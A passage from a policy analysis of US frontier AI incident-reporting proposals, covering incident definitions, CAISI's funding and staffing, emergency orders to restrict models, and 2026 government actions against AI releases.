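A law that covers capabilities should name them separately from incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for events that caused harm or could have done so, and a company could argue that a high score on a biology test was not such an event. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem because three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The bill also shortens the deadline from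 15 days in an earlier House draft to three.

Senate negotiators, including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Officials could then ask questions at any time, but they would still need some reason to ask. Reuters considered the measure unlikely to become law, partly because President Trump said existing powers were enough.

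### Whether governments could use early notice

Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. No American body clearly has all four. CAISI has technical staff and can run classified tests, but it receives only $10 million a year and cannot block a release. It also lacks formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Former officials have described informal reporting to the White House, which raises doubts about its independence.

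The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for three years. Some of this money would have to pay for people who can interpret reports quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the government can maintain enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously.

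The group lists five areas of risk, including cyber security and automated AI research. If officials examined five developers in each area twice a year, and each examination took four people one month, the work would total 200 months a year. That would require about 17 full-time staff, not counting anyone who handles urgent warnings. The group would later let accredited private evaluators do some examinations, but the government would still judge whether safety standards were adequate.

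Agencies' legal powers vary more than their budgets. California's emergency office can't stop a release, while the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to test the most capable models but only let it recommend mitigations. By contrast, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models.

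Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes emergency orders that could cover development and internal use as well as release. The orders would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. Officials could then act on an early report before they had complete evidence, and the time limit would reduce the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before anything stopped.

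The federal government has already acted without such a law. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic remove public access to its most advanced models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). CNA reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (Americans for Responsible Innovation) calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

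Officials can respond quickly, but companies can't easily predict how. A developer that fears an early report could lead to an unexplained ban has a reason to delay the report or avoid running the test. Published criteria for restricting a model and a quick way to challenge a restriction would make it safer for companies to report uncertain findings.

Early notice can still be useful to an agency that has no power to restrict a model. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cyber findings to cyber security agencies and biological findings to biosecurity agencies, instead of sending everything to one body. A cyber agency could tell hospitals to replace exposed systems while CAISI was still checking the developer's results. The agency would need permission to pass on a warning from a confidential report, and hospitals would need money and staff to act on it.
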